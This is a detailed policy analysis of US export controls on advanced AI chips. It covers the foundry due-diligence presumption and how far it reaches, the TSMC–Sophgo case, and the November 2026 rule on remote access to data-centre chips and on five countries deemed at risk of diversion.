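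Democrats treated the guidance as an admission. Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey senator, said the administration's failure to update its rules might have helped China's military, and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. They also demanded "clear and comprehensive guidance", evidently because they thought the one page BIS had just published was not enough. FDD wanted Congress to investigate how many chips had been sold.

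*What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain. Trade lawyers and industry insiders told Liu that the guidance could have a far more limited effect than the official reaction suggested. The lawyers considered it a clarification rather than a new restriction.

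American law firms took much the same view, and Crowell & Moring wrote that the 2023 requirement "remains in full force". This lends less support to BIS's account of the past than it appears to, because a lawyer advising an exporter in June 2026 had to say what BIS would enforce from then on, and the guidance was clear on that point. Few of the firms said whether a client that had sold in 2025 had broken the law. Greenberg Traurig came closest, warning about inadvertent violations and saying that the announcement had not changed any licence requirements from before 2025.

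## Whether chip factories must still check their customers

The anonymous memo of May 2026 described a second gap, this one involving the factories that make chips. Nvidia, AMD and most of their competitors only design chips and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to produce them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and order them from TSMC, if TSMC didn't realise what it was making or for whom.

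### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei had already obtained silicon made by TSMC once, although US rules had stopped TSMC from supplying it in 2020. The Canadian research firm TechInsights found the silicon in October 2024 when it took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips with a matching design from TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

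TSMC made "millions" of these processors, according to Hawkins. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies (a die is the piece of silicon inside a chip package). Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in April that the figure was nearly three million. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C contains two dies, so two million would make about a million processors. The 910C is weaker than Nvidia's best chips, but a million is about seven times the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

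Reuters also reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Since the maximum is twice the value of the transactions, a penalty that large would require at least $500 million in sales. BIS had apparently not imposed one by mid-2026, when Miller & Chevalier still ranked Applied Materials' $252 million penalty as the second-highest in the agency's history, behind the $300 million that the hard drive maker Seagate paid in 2023.

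### What a foundry can and cannot see

A foundry could make millions of AI processors without knowing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the preamble to the foundry due diligence rule that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and that it is hard to work out a chip's performance from the file anyway. The foundry also often ships bare dies to a packaging company, which may combine several of them into a much more powerful product.

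BIS had tried to deal with this in 2023 by publishing a warning sign. A foundry was supposed to investigate when a product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory found in most advanced AI chips. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds in ECCN 3A090, and that a customer could order a die just below the limit and have another company package it.

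In January 2025, BIS stopped relying on what customers said about a chip's performance. It based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the approximate number of transistors, both of which a foundry can check.

### Which chips are presumed to be AI chips

The rule applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips for others. When they want to export, reexport or transfer an advanced logic chip, they must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Under the rule, a logic chip is advanced if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or if it uses three-dimensional transistors.

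That definition takes in a huge number of ordinary products. Apple's phone processors meet it, as do many chips for cars and network equipment. The presumption is therefore often wrong, and BIS expected foundries to rebut it in most cases. It gave them three ways to do so:

- **The designer.** If BIS has approved or authorised the designer, the foundry can rely on the designer's data sheet showing that the chip is below the 3A090.a thresholds.
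- **The foundry's own packaging.** If the foundry packages the chip outside the D:5 countries and Macau, it can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packaging company.** A packager on BIS's list can certify the same thing.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Infineon, and 24 packagers, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau can't join either list.

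Authorised designers are a looser category. At first it covered any designer that was headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of American allies, had no Chinese parent, and agreed to give the foundry information about itself. Under the January 2025 text, a designer also had to apply for approval after 13 April 2026, and it lost its authorised status 180 days after applying, even if BIS had not yet decided on the application.

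The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres has about 27 billion, which is under the limit. Two such dies in one package have 54 billion, so it matters who does the packaging. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The published text gives no higher figure for 2028, presumably by mistake.

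If none of the three routes is available, the foundry must follow the licence requirements for 3A090.a chips, even if the customer says the chip is for washing machines. The presumption binds only foundries. In practice it concerns their deliveries to designers and packagers, and it doesn't apply to finished computers.

### Quarterly reports

Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorised designers that fall, or are presumed to fall, under 3A090.a. They give the product names and quantities, and attach a vetting form for each designer. The form has 21 questions, such as whether the designer lacks a website, whether any company in its corporate hierarchy is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and whether the designer is paying more than the market price. A "yes" is a warning sign that the foundry must resolve before going ahead.

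Foundries don't have to report on approved designers, because BIS and other departments have already vetted those designers. They also don't have to report under this section on designers in neither category, because BIS expected to receive licence applications for those orders if the foundry couldn't rebut the presumption.

### Khan's argument

Saif Khan worked on both the AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule in the Biden administration. According to Hawkins, Khan says the Trump administration arguably nullified the foundry rule in May 2025 without rescinding any of it, because the AI Diffusion Rule had provided the foundry rule's "crucial legal hook".

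The argument depends on the difference between classifying a chip and requiring a licence for it. The presumption only classifies a chip under 3A090.a. Section 742.6 of the EAR sets out whether the foundry then needs a licence, and the AI Diffusion Rule had just added the worldwide requirement there. If BIS doesn't enforce that requirement, a foundry can presume that a chip falls under 3A090.a and still ship it to most countries without a licence.

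BIS designed the two rules as a pair, writing in the foundry rule that the worldwide requirement "works in conjunction with" the presumption. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) described the two rules as together establishing a worldwide licence requirement. Yet they never operated together in full. Foundries had to comply with the presumption from 31 January 2025, but BIS gave up enforcing the worldwide requirement two days before exporters had to comply with it.

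A foundry could also argue, as with servers shipped from Taiwan, that a chip going from Taiwan to Malaysia might not have been subject to the EAR under the narrower foreign direct product rule that applied before 2025.

### One order, step by step

Suppose that in late 2025 a small company in Singapore asks a Taiwanese foundry to make what it calls a networking chip. It wants the foundry to use a 5-nanometre process and send the dies to a packager in Malaysia that isn't on BIS's list. The finished product will have 60 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A Beijing company secretly owns the Singapore company.

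1. The chip uses a process more advanced than 16/14 nanometres, so the foundry must presume that it is in 3A090.a.
2. The designer is not on the approved list. Singapore is in neither group A:1 nor A:5, so the designer isn't authorised either, and its data sheet counts for nothing.
3. The foundry is not doing the packaging and the packager is not approved. The product would have too many transistors in any case.
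4. The foundry therefore has to treat the dies as 3A090.a and look up whether it needs a licence to send them to Malaysia.

The first three steps work as BIS intended, and would even if the customer's papers were perfect. The duty ends at the fourth step because there was no destination-based requirement for Malaysia before 2025, and BIS has said it won't enforce the one it added. The foundry has identified a probable AI chip from an unknown customer, but the rule doesn't stop it from shipping the chip.

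The result depends on who the customer is and which reading of the May 2025 announcement one accepts. For a chip that the foundry must presume to be in 3A090.a, delivered in Malaysia:

| Customer | AI Diffusion Rule enforced | BIS's position in May 2026 | If the headquarters-based requirement had lapsed | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly owned subsidiary of a Beijing company | Licence | Licence | No licence | Licence |
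| Front company with a hidden Beijing parent | Licence | Licence, but the foundry may not know | No licence | Licence |
| Independent Singapore company | Licence, except for some small orders | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The memo described the broad gap shown in the fourth column. People familiar with the discussions told Hawkins that, hypothetically, TSMC or Samsung might have been able to make advanced chips for Tencent legally. That would have been possible only if both the worldwide and the headquarters-based requirements had lapsed and Tencent took delivery outside China.

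The narrower version is harder to dismiss. Even if BIS is right that sales to Chinese subsidiaries always needed a licence, a foundry has to know that it is dealing with one. The presumption was meant to make that unnecessary by requiring a licence for any suspicious chip unless the foundry could show that it was harmless. Without the worldwide requirement, the foundry must again rely on ownership papers, a check that a well-prepared front company can pass.

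A straightforward repeat of the Sophgo order would still have needed a licence, since Sophgo is a Chinese company and deliveries to China remained controlled. The presumption would have helped in that case too, because TSMC would have had to treat the dies as AI chips whatever Sophgo said about them.

### Whether the May 2026 guidance made it worse

Khan also argued, with good reason, that the guidance of 31 May 2026 worsened the problem. Before the guidance, a cautious foundry could not be sure how much of the worldwide requirement BIS had given up. BIS then confirmed that it would enforce the requirement against Chinese-owned buyers. Crowell & Moring inferred that the non-enforcement policy still applied to destination-based controls on all other buyers. A foundry would count a front company among those other buyers if it hadn't discovered the company's Chinese owner.

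BIS defended its position on Chinese subsidiaries by saying that the headquarters-based requirement survived because it dated from 2023. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because before the AI Diffusion Rule there was no general requirement to get a licence for an independent company in Singapore or Malaysia.

Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, had complained that BIS never said clearly which rules it had stopped enforcing. The foundry rule is probably the best example. Foundries had to decide whether a rule that BIS still enforced depended on one it had stopped enforcing, while server makers had to decide only whether one clause still applied to their customer.

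The argument is weaker against the reporting duty, at least on paper, because that duty depends on how a chip is classified, not on whether anyone needs a licence. But a designer becomes authorised only by agreeing to provide information, and the main reason to agree is to avoid a licence requirement. If no licence is required, a designer can refuse and the foundry can still ship the chips.

### BIS's reply

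A BIS official told Hawkins that the foundry gap did not exist and that the agency had not rescinded any part of the rule. Miller & Chevalier also wrote in mid-2026 that the foundry rule remained in effect. Both statements are correct about the rule's text, but Khan claims that the rule has little left to apply to, not that BIS rescinded it.

BIS could make a better argument from the preamble to the foundry rule, where it wrote that "this [interim final rule] imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packagers for shipments anywhere in the world. On this reading, the worldwide requirement for foundries comes from both the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule. The May 2025 announcement mentioned only the AI Diffusion Rule, so a foundry would have needed a licence for the Singapore company's order throughout.

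But the same sentence refers readers to section 742.6 for the requirement itself. Under the presumption's operative text, a foundry must comply with the licence requirements "applicable to items specified in 3A090.a"; the text doesn't create a new requirement. A preamble can help interpret an ambiguous rule but can't add a duty that the rule lacks. Khan's reading of the text is therefore better, although a court might give some weight to BIS's evident intention that the two rules work together.

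In June 2026 the official said that BIS was considering further public guidance on the foundry rule. BIS does not appear to have issued any. The FAQ of 17 June did not cover the rule, and in August Moolenaar was still asking Kessler to confirm that it was in effect. BIS next addressed the subject publicly in the November rule.

### What changed in November 2026

BIS made two changes that matter for foundries. First, it added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. This restores the missing fourth step for the Singapore company's order, because the foundry now needs a licence to send 3A090.a dies to Malaysia, regardless of who owns the customer, unless the American exception applies.

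The second was to make the presumption harder to rebut. The Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the number of ways to rebut it for designers in places where advanced chips need a licence, and said this would give the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use chip factories elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the options left to them depend on where they are located or where their ultimate parent is headquartered. The change does not affect Nvidia or Apple.

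The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported that BIS had sharply restricted the route through approved packagers, which chipmakers had used to quickly process orders from designers in third countries (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). According to the article, BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in those countries. The article also described concern about the effects on Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers.

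The transistor count could also miss a controlled chip even when the packager was honest. A die of 300 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,000 has a performance density of 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, it has only about 27 billion transistors, so the packager could certify it and the foundry would treat it as uncontrolled. A buyer willing to connect many of these small chips could have built a useful cluster. Sending such orders through the licensing system lets BIS look at the customer as well as the chip, though it burdens a Malaysian company that really is designing a chip for cars.

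### How much of the gap is left

The gap is now much smaller, but BIS hasn't closed it. It rescinded the worldwide requirement in the same rule, so a chip's classification still has no effect where no other licence requirement applies. If the Singapore company has its dies packaged in the Philippines and delivered to a customer there, the foundry must presume that they are AI chips but has no destination-based reason to apply for a licence. The company's hidden Beijing parent still triggers the headquarters-based requirement, but this has an effect only if someone discovers the parent.

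The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five, which would help if front companies moved, but only after someone noticed. BIS also says that to comply with the new limits on remote computing, foreign foundries must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Foundries are therefore clearly required once more to check their customers, wherever they are. But this requirement stops a shipment only if the checks uncover the truth, whereas the original presumption would have stopped it even if they didn't.

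In practice, relatively few orders are likely to slip through. Thousands of companies can resell a server, but BIS noted in 2025 that only a small number of foundries can make chips in this class. TSMC in particular has good reason to be careful after the Sophgo case. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the Commerce Department had also sent TSMC a letter restricting shipments to China of AI chips made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. Such a letter doesn't depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, but its reported terms would not necessarily cover a delivery to Malaysia.

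No public evidence shows that a foundry used the gap between May 2025 and November 2026 to make chips for a Chinese company. If one did, the November rule doesn't settle whether it broke the law. BIS could rely on the headquarters-based requirement if the customer had a Chinese parent, and the foundry could argue that its chips weren't subject to the EAR when it shipped them from Taiwan.

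## Remote access to chips and the rule of November 2026

The November 2026 rule deals mainly with rented chips, and the foundry provisions are a small part of it. Before the rule, an engineer in Hangzhou could log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on thousands of Blackwell chips and download the result. Nobody needed a licence for the rental as long as the data centre had no Chinese parent company.

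### Why renting chips needed no licence

When a customer rents a chip remotely, the chip stays where it is. The customer sends data and gets results back, neither of which is usually a controlled item. BIS therefore left grid and cloud computing outside the EAR in an advisory opinion of January 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014.

BIS treated software in much the same way, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company did not export a program by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

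BIS took these positions years before it controlled AI chips. It controls the chips because of what large numbers of them can do together, and a rented cluster can train the same model as one the customer owns. There are still reasons to treat the two differently, since the owner of a rented cluster can cut the customer off and the customer can't move the chips to a military laboratory. But the customer can keep any model it has already trained.

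Supporters of tighter controls accepted that rentals were legal, so they wanted new legislation. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that the existing physical controls did not cover remote access, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House passed the bill, as it had an earlier version in 2024.

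BIS's May 2025 policy statement restricted chip rentals only for training models meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It did not cover running finished models, and it applied only if the data-centre owner knew what the model was for, which owners seldom do. Renting chips to a Chinese internet company for an ordinary chatbot therefore remained lawful. The November 2026 rule added a test based on computing power, which an owner can measure.

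### Megaspeed and the delay

By late August 2026 officials were drafting restrictions, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The restrictions became urgent in November because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies. American officials suspect Megaspeed of also diverting chips to China, which it denies. In the week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed.

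The public argument about Megaspeed combined two complaints, that it sent chips to China and that it rented them out. Sending them to China would have been illegal all along, and a rule on rentals does little about such smuggling. Renting them out was generally legal if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, and prosecuting smugglers would not have stopped it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Commerce replied in a joint statement with the Justice Department on the day of the rule's release (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026). According to the statement, investigators opened a case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang.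 The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

This timeline shows that Commerce had not ignored Megaspeed, but it doesn't rebut Bessent's complaint, because Nvidia's list bound only Nvidia and an investigation does not stop server makers from selling to its target. Commerce could have imposed a licence requirement on sales to Megaspeed after the visit in June 2025. It may have held back to protect the criminal case, though neither department said so.

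*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on six unnamed sources. Caputo and Curi report that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted each time. They also report that in May officials shared a classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. At the November meeting in the Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". After Trump decided to go ahead, Lutnick reportedly offered to come back with some options. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

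The sources may have wanted to embarrass Lutnick, since everyone else in the room reportedly disagreed with him. But Tang reports that Trump himself suggested on 16 November that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, which makes the delay fairly credible. It is less clear that Lutnick delayed the remote-access rule in particular, because the decisions Caputo and Curi describe concerned companies suspected of diverting chips, above all Megaspeed.

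### Who wrote the rule

BIS filed the rule on 16 November, eleven days after the Oval Office meeting. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with both ordering the rule and drafting it. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, said the wording suggested that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, 2026).

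Commerce probably did some of the work on the rule. Two people familiar with the process said shortly before the release that the department was finalising the rule, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. BIS also named its own staff as the contacts for questions.

BIS issued the rule under its own authority, so it binds exporters no matter who drafted it. The authorship matters more for how the government will apply the rule. BIS will handle the licence applications, and the departments of Defense, Energy and State will review them. The Treasury and the National Security Council have no vote. Officials who reportedly resisted the restrictions will therefore administer them, and the officials who wrote them will have to rely on informal influence.

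Trump did little to settle the disagreement. A few hours after the release, as he left for Asia to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he told reporters that there were "two different views", one that the US should not insult China and the other that it should "do what you have to do". He would not call either wrong. He also said "I'll make a decision", although the rule was already out. Waldvogel and colleagues concluded that the dispute over how far to restrict China's access was unresolved. After the trip, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

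### When a data centre's chips need a licence

The new control is in § 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced computing items anywhere in the world if it has knowledge that they will go into a data centre providing a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers both classes of AI chip, the computers and ".z" products that contain them, and related software and technology.

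BIS still controls the movement of hardware and did not redefine renting as an export, but an exporter now has to consider who will use the hardware remotely. Wiley concluded that the rule materially narrows the old advisory opinions but does not "entirely upend" them.

The knowledge condition makes § 744.24 weaker than the headquarters-based requirement for direct sales of ".a" items, which has no such condition. A server maker that sells to a Philippine data centre violates § 744.24 only if it knew about the Chinese tenant, or knew there was a high probability of one and ignored it. The control also covers indirect access, so the parties can't avoid it by having a cloud reseller in Singapore sign the contract.

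BIS will review an application case by case if a Philippine company wants to buy 1,000 H200s to rent to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Manila. If the subsidiary wants to buy the chips itself, its application faces a presumption of denial. BIS may consider a rental less risky because someone else controls the machines. The difference gives Chinese companies a reason to rent instead of buying.

The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security said these did not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems. But a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, so a data centre that relies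 on the exemption needs some way to see what the customer is running.

Exporters also can't rely on the de minimis rule, which ordinarily leaves a foreign-made product outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. Under § 744.24, a covered American item stays controlled even when built into a foreign product, if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. A system builder therefore can't avoid the control by putting a few American processors into a much more expensive foreign machine.

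### How many chips the threshold allows

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing that figure by the TPP of one chip gives the number a data centre can provide to Chinese customers without a licence under § 744.24:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips within the threshold | Complete eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 570 | 71 |
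| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 | 41 |

At $300,000 to $500,000 a server, 41 servers with B200s cost roughly $12 million to $20 million. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an ordinary Malaysian buyer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. The threshold is low enough to cover any business remotely like Megaspeed's, whose 136,000 chips would amount to more than 100 times the threshold if they were H200s.

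BIS set the threshold in units of computing power, so the number of chips it allows will fall as chips improve. For example, 120 future chips with a TPP of 100,000 each would reach it.

BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings. Data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. According to Morrison Foerster, operators with several sites should consider whether BIS would combine them, and whether to separate the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. A cautious operator would also add its Chinese tenants together, because the threshold applies to what the data centre provides, and two tenants with 400 H200s each would together exceed it.

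### Later changes of use and existing customers

A data centre might buy 5,000 chips in good faith for Malaysian customers and sign up a Chinese one two years later. The chips would not move, but the EAR treat a change of end use within a country as an in-country transfer. The owner or operator therefore needs a licence before providing the Chinese customer with more than 12,000,000 TPP. This applies even to an operator that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

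For data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule, continuing the service is not obviously a change of use. BIS gave these data centres 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The operator has little time, because it must obtain the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so an operator with an average wait would have to apply by about 17 December. Applications that raise questions about remote users could easily take longer.

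The deadline may also apply to Chinese companies' own data centres. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia that runs servers for its parent provides computing power to a company headquartered in China. In May 2026 BIS told bona fide operators that they could keep using equipment they already had, "until further notice". But BIS said only that the May guidance did not require them to stop, so that assurance might not protect them from a later rule.

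Exporters with shipments already on the way received a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

### The five countries

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. It put this requirement in the clause of § 742.6 that previously contained the worldwide licence requirement. The new requirement applies regardless of who the customer is or what the exporter knows, so an exporter needs a licence to send even a single server to a Malaysian university with no Chinese connections, unless an exception applies.

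BIS can ask about the tenants before chips leave for Kuala Lumpur, rather than relying on the seller to notice a hidden Chinese tenant, as it does for Manila. This makes up for some of the weakness of the knowledge condition.

The licence requirement does not apply to buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller reports the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence from BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. White House spokesman Matthew Middleton presented this as an advantage, saying the rule would help get advanced chips to American AI firms instead of "Chinese shell companies", though most local data-centre companies in the region are neither.

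The exclusion removes only the country requirement. If the American cloud company rents 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to a Beijing company, it still needs a licence under § 744.24. A California company with a Chinese parent would still need a licence to export to its Malaysian data centre because of the parent, even though its own headquarters is in the United States.

The two new requirements combine as follows for new shipments of H200s:

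| Buyer and use | Licence under § 744.24? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian data centre buys 2,000 for local customers | No | Yes |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 for its own use | No | No, if the seller reports it |
| The same data centre buys 1,000 to rent to a Beijing company | Yes | No, if the seller reports it |
| Philippine data centre buys 1,000 to rent to a Beijing company | Yes | No |
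| Philippine data centre buys 700 to rent to a Beijing company | No | No |
| Philippine data centre buys 5,000 for a Chinese shop's product recommendations | No | No |

Singapore and Malaysia had tried to show that they were acting on their own. In the week before the rule, Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia and perhaps on to other countries. Malaysia said it was investigating re-exports and would not "allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

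The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio held both posts when the rule came out. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) emphasises how much discretion this and other parts of the rule give Lutnick. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

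### What is left of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after announcing that it would. The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, several of the licence exceptions that went with it, and the control on the weights of closed AI models. A Polish company can now buy Blackwell servers without a licence under the text of the EAR. Previously, it had to rely on the press release announcing the rescission.

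The rescission also clarifies the position of countries such as Saudi Arabia, which the May 2026 guidance had left uncertain. BIS has explicitly restored the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

Morrison Foerster identified two important parts that BIS kept. One is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, a server built in Taiwan and shipped to the Philippines might not be subject to the EAR, and § 744.24 would not apply to it. The other is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Broadly, it lets companies without a Chinese parent receive chips to develop, make or store products, but not to run AI models. Without the exception, a factory in Malaysia that assembles servers would need a licence for its chip supply under the new country requirement.

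Because the control on model weights was dropped, a Chinese company that rents chips within the threshold can train a closed model abroad and bring it to China without asking BIS for permission.

BIS called the control on rentals a "logical extension" of existing ones, because exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips "for" companies with a Chinese parent. This was BIS's reading of the law in November 2026, and it is consistent with the view that the headquarters-based requirement never lapsed. But BIS had already taken that position in guidance and was unlikely to contradict it, so the statement adds little to the evidence about 2025.

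### Rentals below the threshold

A cluster of 757 H200s is small by the standards of the leading AI companies, but still useful. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so 757 H200s could do the same work in about five months.

A Chinese company could also rent 757 chips in each of many unconnected data centres, but it would need 133 sites to assemble 100,000 H200s. It couldn't easily use them to train one very large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and sites networked closely enough for that would probably count as linked.

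Running a finished model is easier to divide among sites, because each site can hold a copy and handle a share of users' questions. If different companies own the sites and only their customer connects them, it is hard to say whether the sites operate "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster said the threshold and the method of adding up sites were key issues for companies to raise in comments on the rule.

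### Finding out who is logged in

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, as it expects foundries to. But a remote user is harder to check than the buyer of a server. The data centre's operator sees an account, a payment and a network address, and a customer can open the account through a Singaporean company and route its traffic through another country.

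The usual methods of enforcement don't help much against unlicensed rentals, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. An officer who visits the data centre will find the right number of chips in the right building. The Senate is considering a proposal for Commerce to track AI chips, which could expose smuggling but not unlicensed rentals.

Money is probably the best evidence. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H200s for a year costs about $13 million, and renting 10,000 costs about $175 million. Few small companies in Singapore can spend that much on computing, so an operator that receives such an order from an unknown customer has good reason to ask who is paying. If it doesn't ask, BIS could infer that it knew. A large Chinese company would also have to record the expense somewhere. The rule is therefore likely to work better against very large rentals, which should concern BIS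 most, than against those just above the threshold.

### Data centres that need no new chips

The threat of "future export restrictions" works only on a company that will want more from the United States. A growing cloud company will need the next generation of chips, but a company that has filled one building with chips and leased it to a Chinese customer for five years may not need anything more.

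Megaspeed is an extreme example. Commerce put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, so American companies need a licence to sell it technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). The listing stops lawful new sales but does not disable the chips Megaspeed already has, and it leaves BIS with fewer penalties left to threaten. BIS could still make it difficult for Megaspeed to get the spare parts, repairs and software updates that a large cluster needs regularly, but the effect would be gradual.

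BIS would have a stronger case against an operator that takes on a new Chinese customer without a licence, because that is a violation in itself. But a foreign operator with no American assets or staff might not pay a fine, and BIS can't seize servers in another country without that government's help.

### Countries outside the list

An exporter still needs no licence to supply an ordinary local buyer in many countries, including the Philippines, Japan and Poland. India is not among the five listed countries either, although the research group C4ADS had traced restricted chips through it into China. Diverting chips to China through another country is illegal whether or not that country is on the list, but BIS gets to review the first buyer only if it is.

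Intermediaries can move to a new country faster than BIS can add it to the country requirement. Setting up a trading company in Manila takes weeks, while BIS would have to notice the orders, persuade the Secretary to act and consult another official before it could add the Philippines. Moving a data centre takes much longer because it needs land, electricity and cooling. The requirement should therefore constrain rental businesses in Malaysia more than it constrains smugglers.

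### Chips that data centres rented out before the rule

Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments with Chinese remote users. If BIS considers some of those deployments unlawful, the operators and their suppliers could face penalties for sales from the past five years. Anyone who knowingly services or finances the equipment could also be at risk.

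Much of the disagreement is probably about what "for" means. BIS requires a licence for chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. Suppose that in 2025 a Beijing company asked a Malaysian company to buy 10,000 chips, lent it money for the purchase, and then used all of them. BIS could argue that the chips were for the Beijing company from the start, whatever the advisory opinions said about selling computing power. BIS would have a much weaker case against a cloud company that bought chips for general use and later rented some of them to Chinese customers.

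The operator could answer that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power was outside the EAR. Its defence would be stronger than that of a server maker that sold directly to a Chinese subsidiary in 2025, because the operator had a written BIS position specifically about its kind of business, while the server maker had to infer from a press release that it needed no licence. The operator would still have to show that its arrangement was a rental and not a disguised purchase.

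### Objections and replies

Lutnick reportedly objected that the controls would start a trade war. The other officials in the Oval Office reportedly replied that China was already doing what he feared. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubted that Beijing would react much. He said its more influential officials want to build up China's own chip industry and wean the country off Nvidia altogether.

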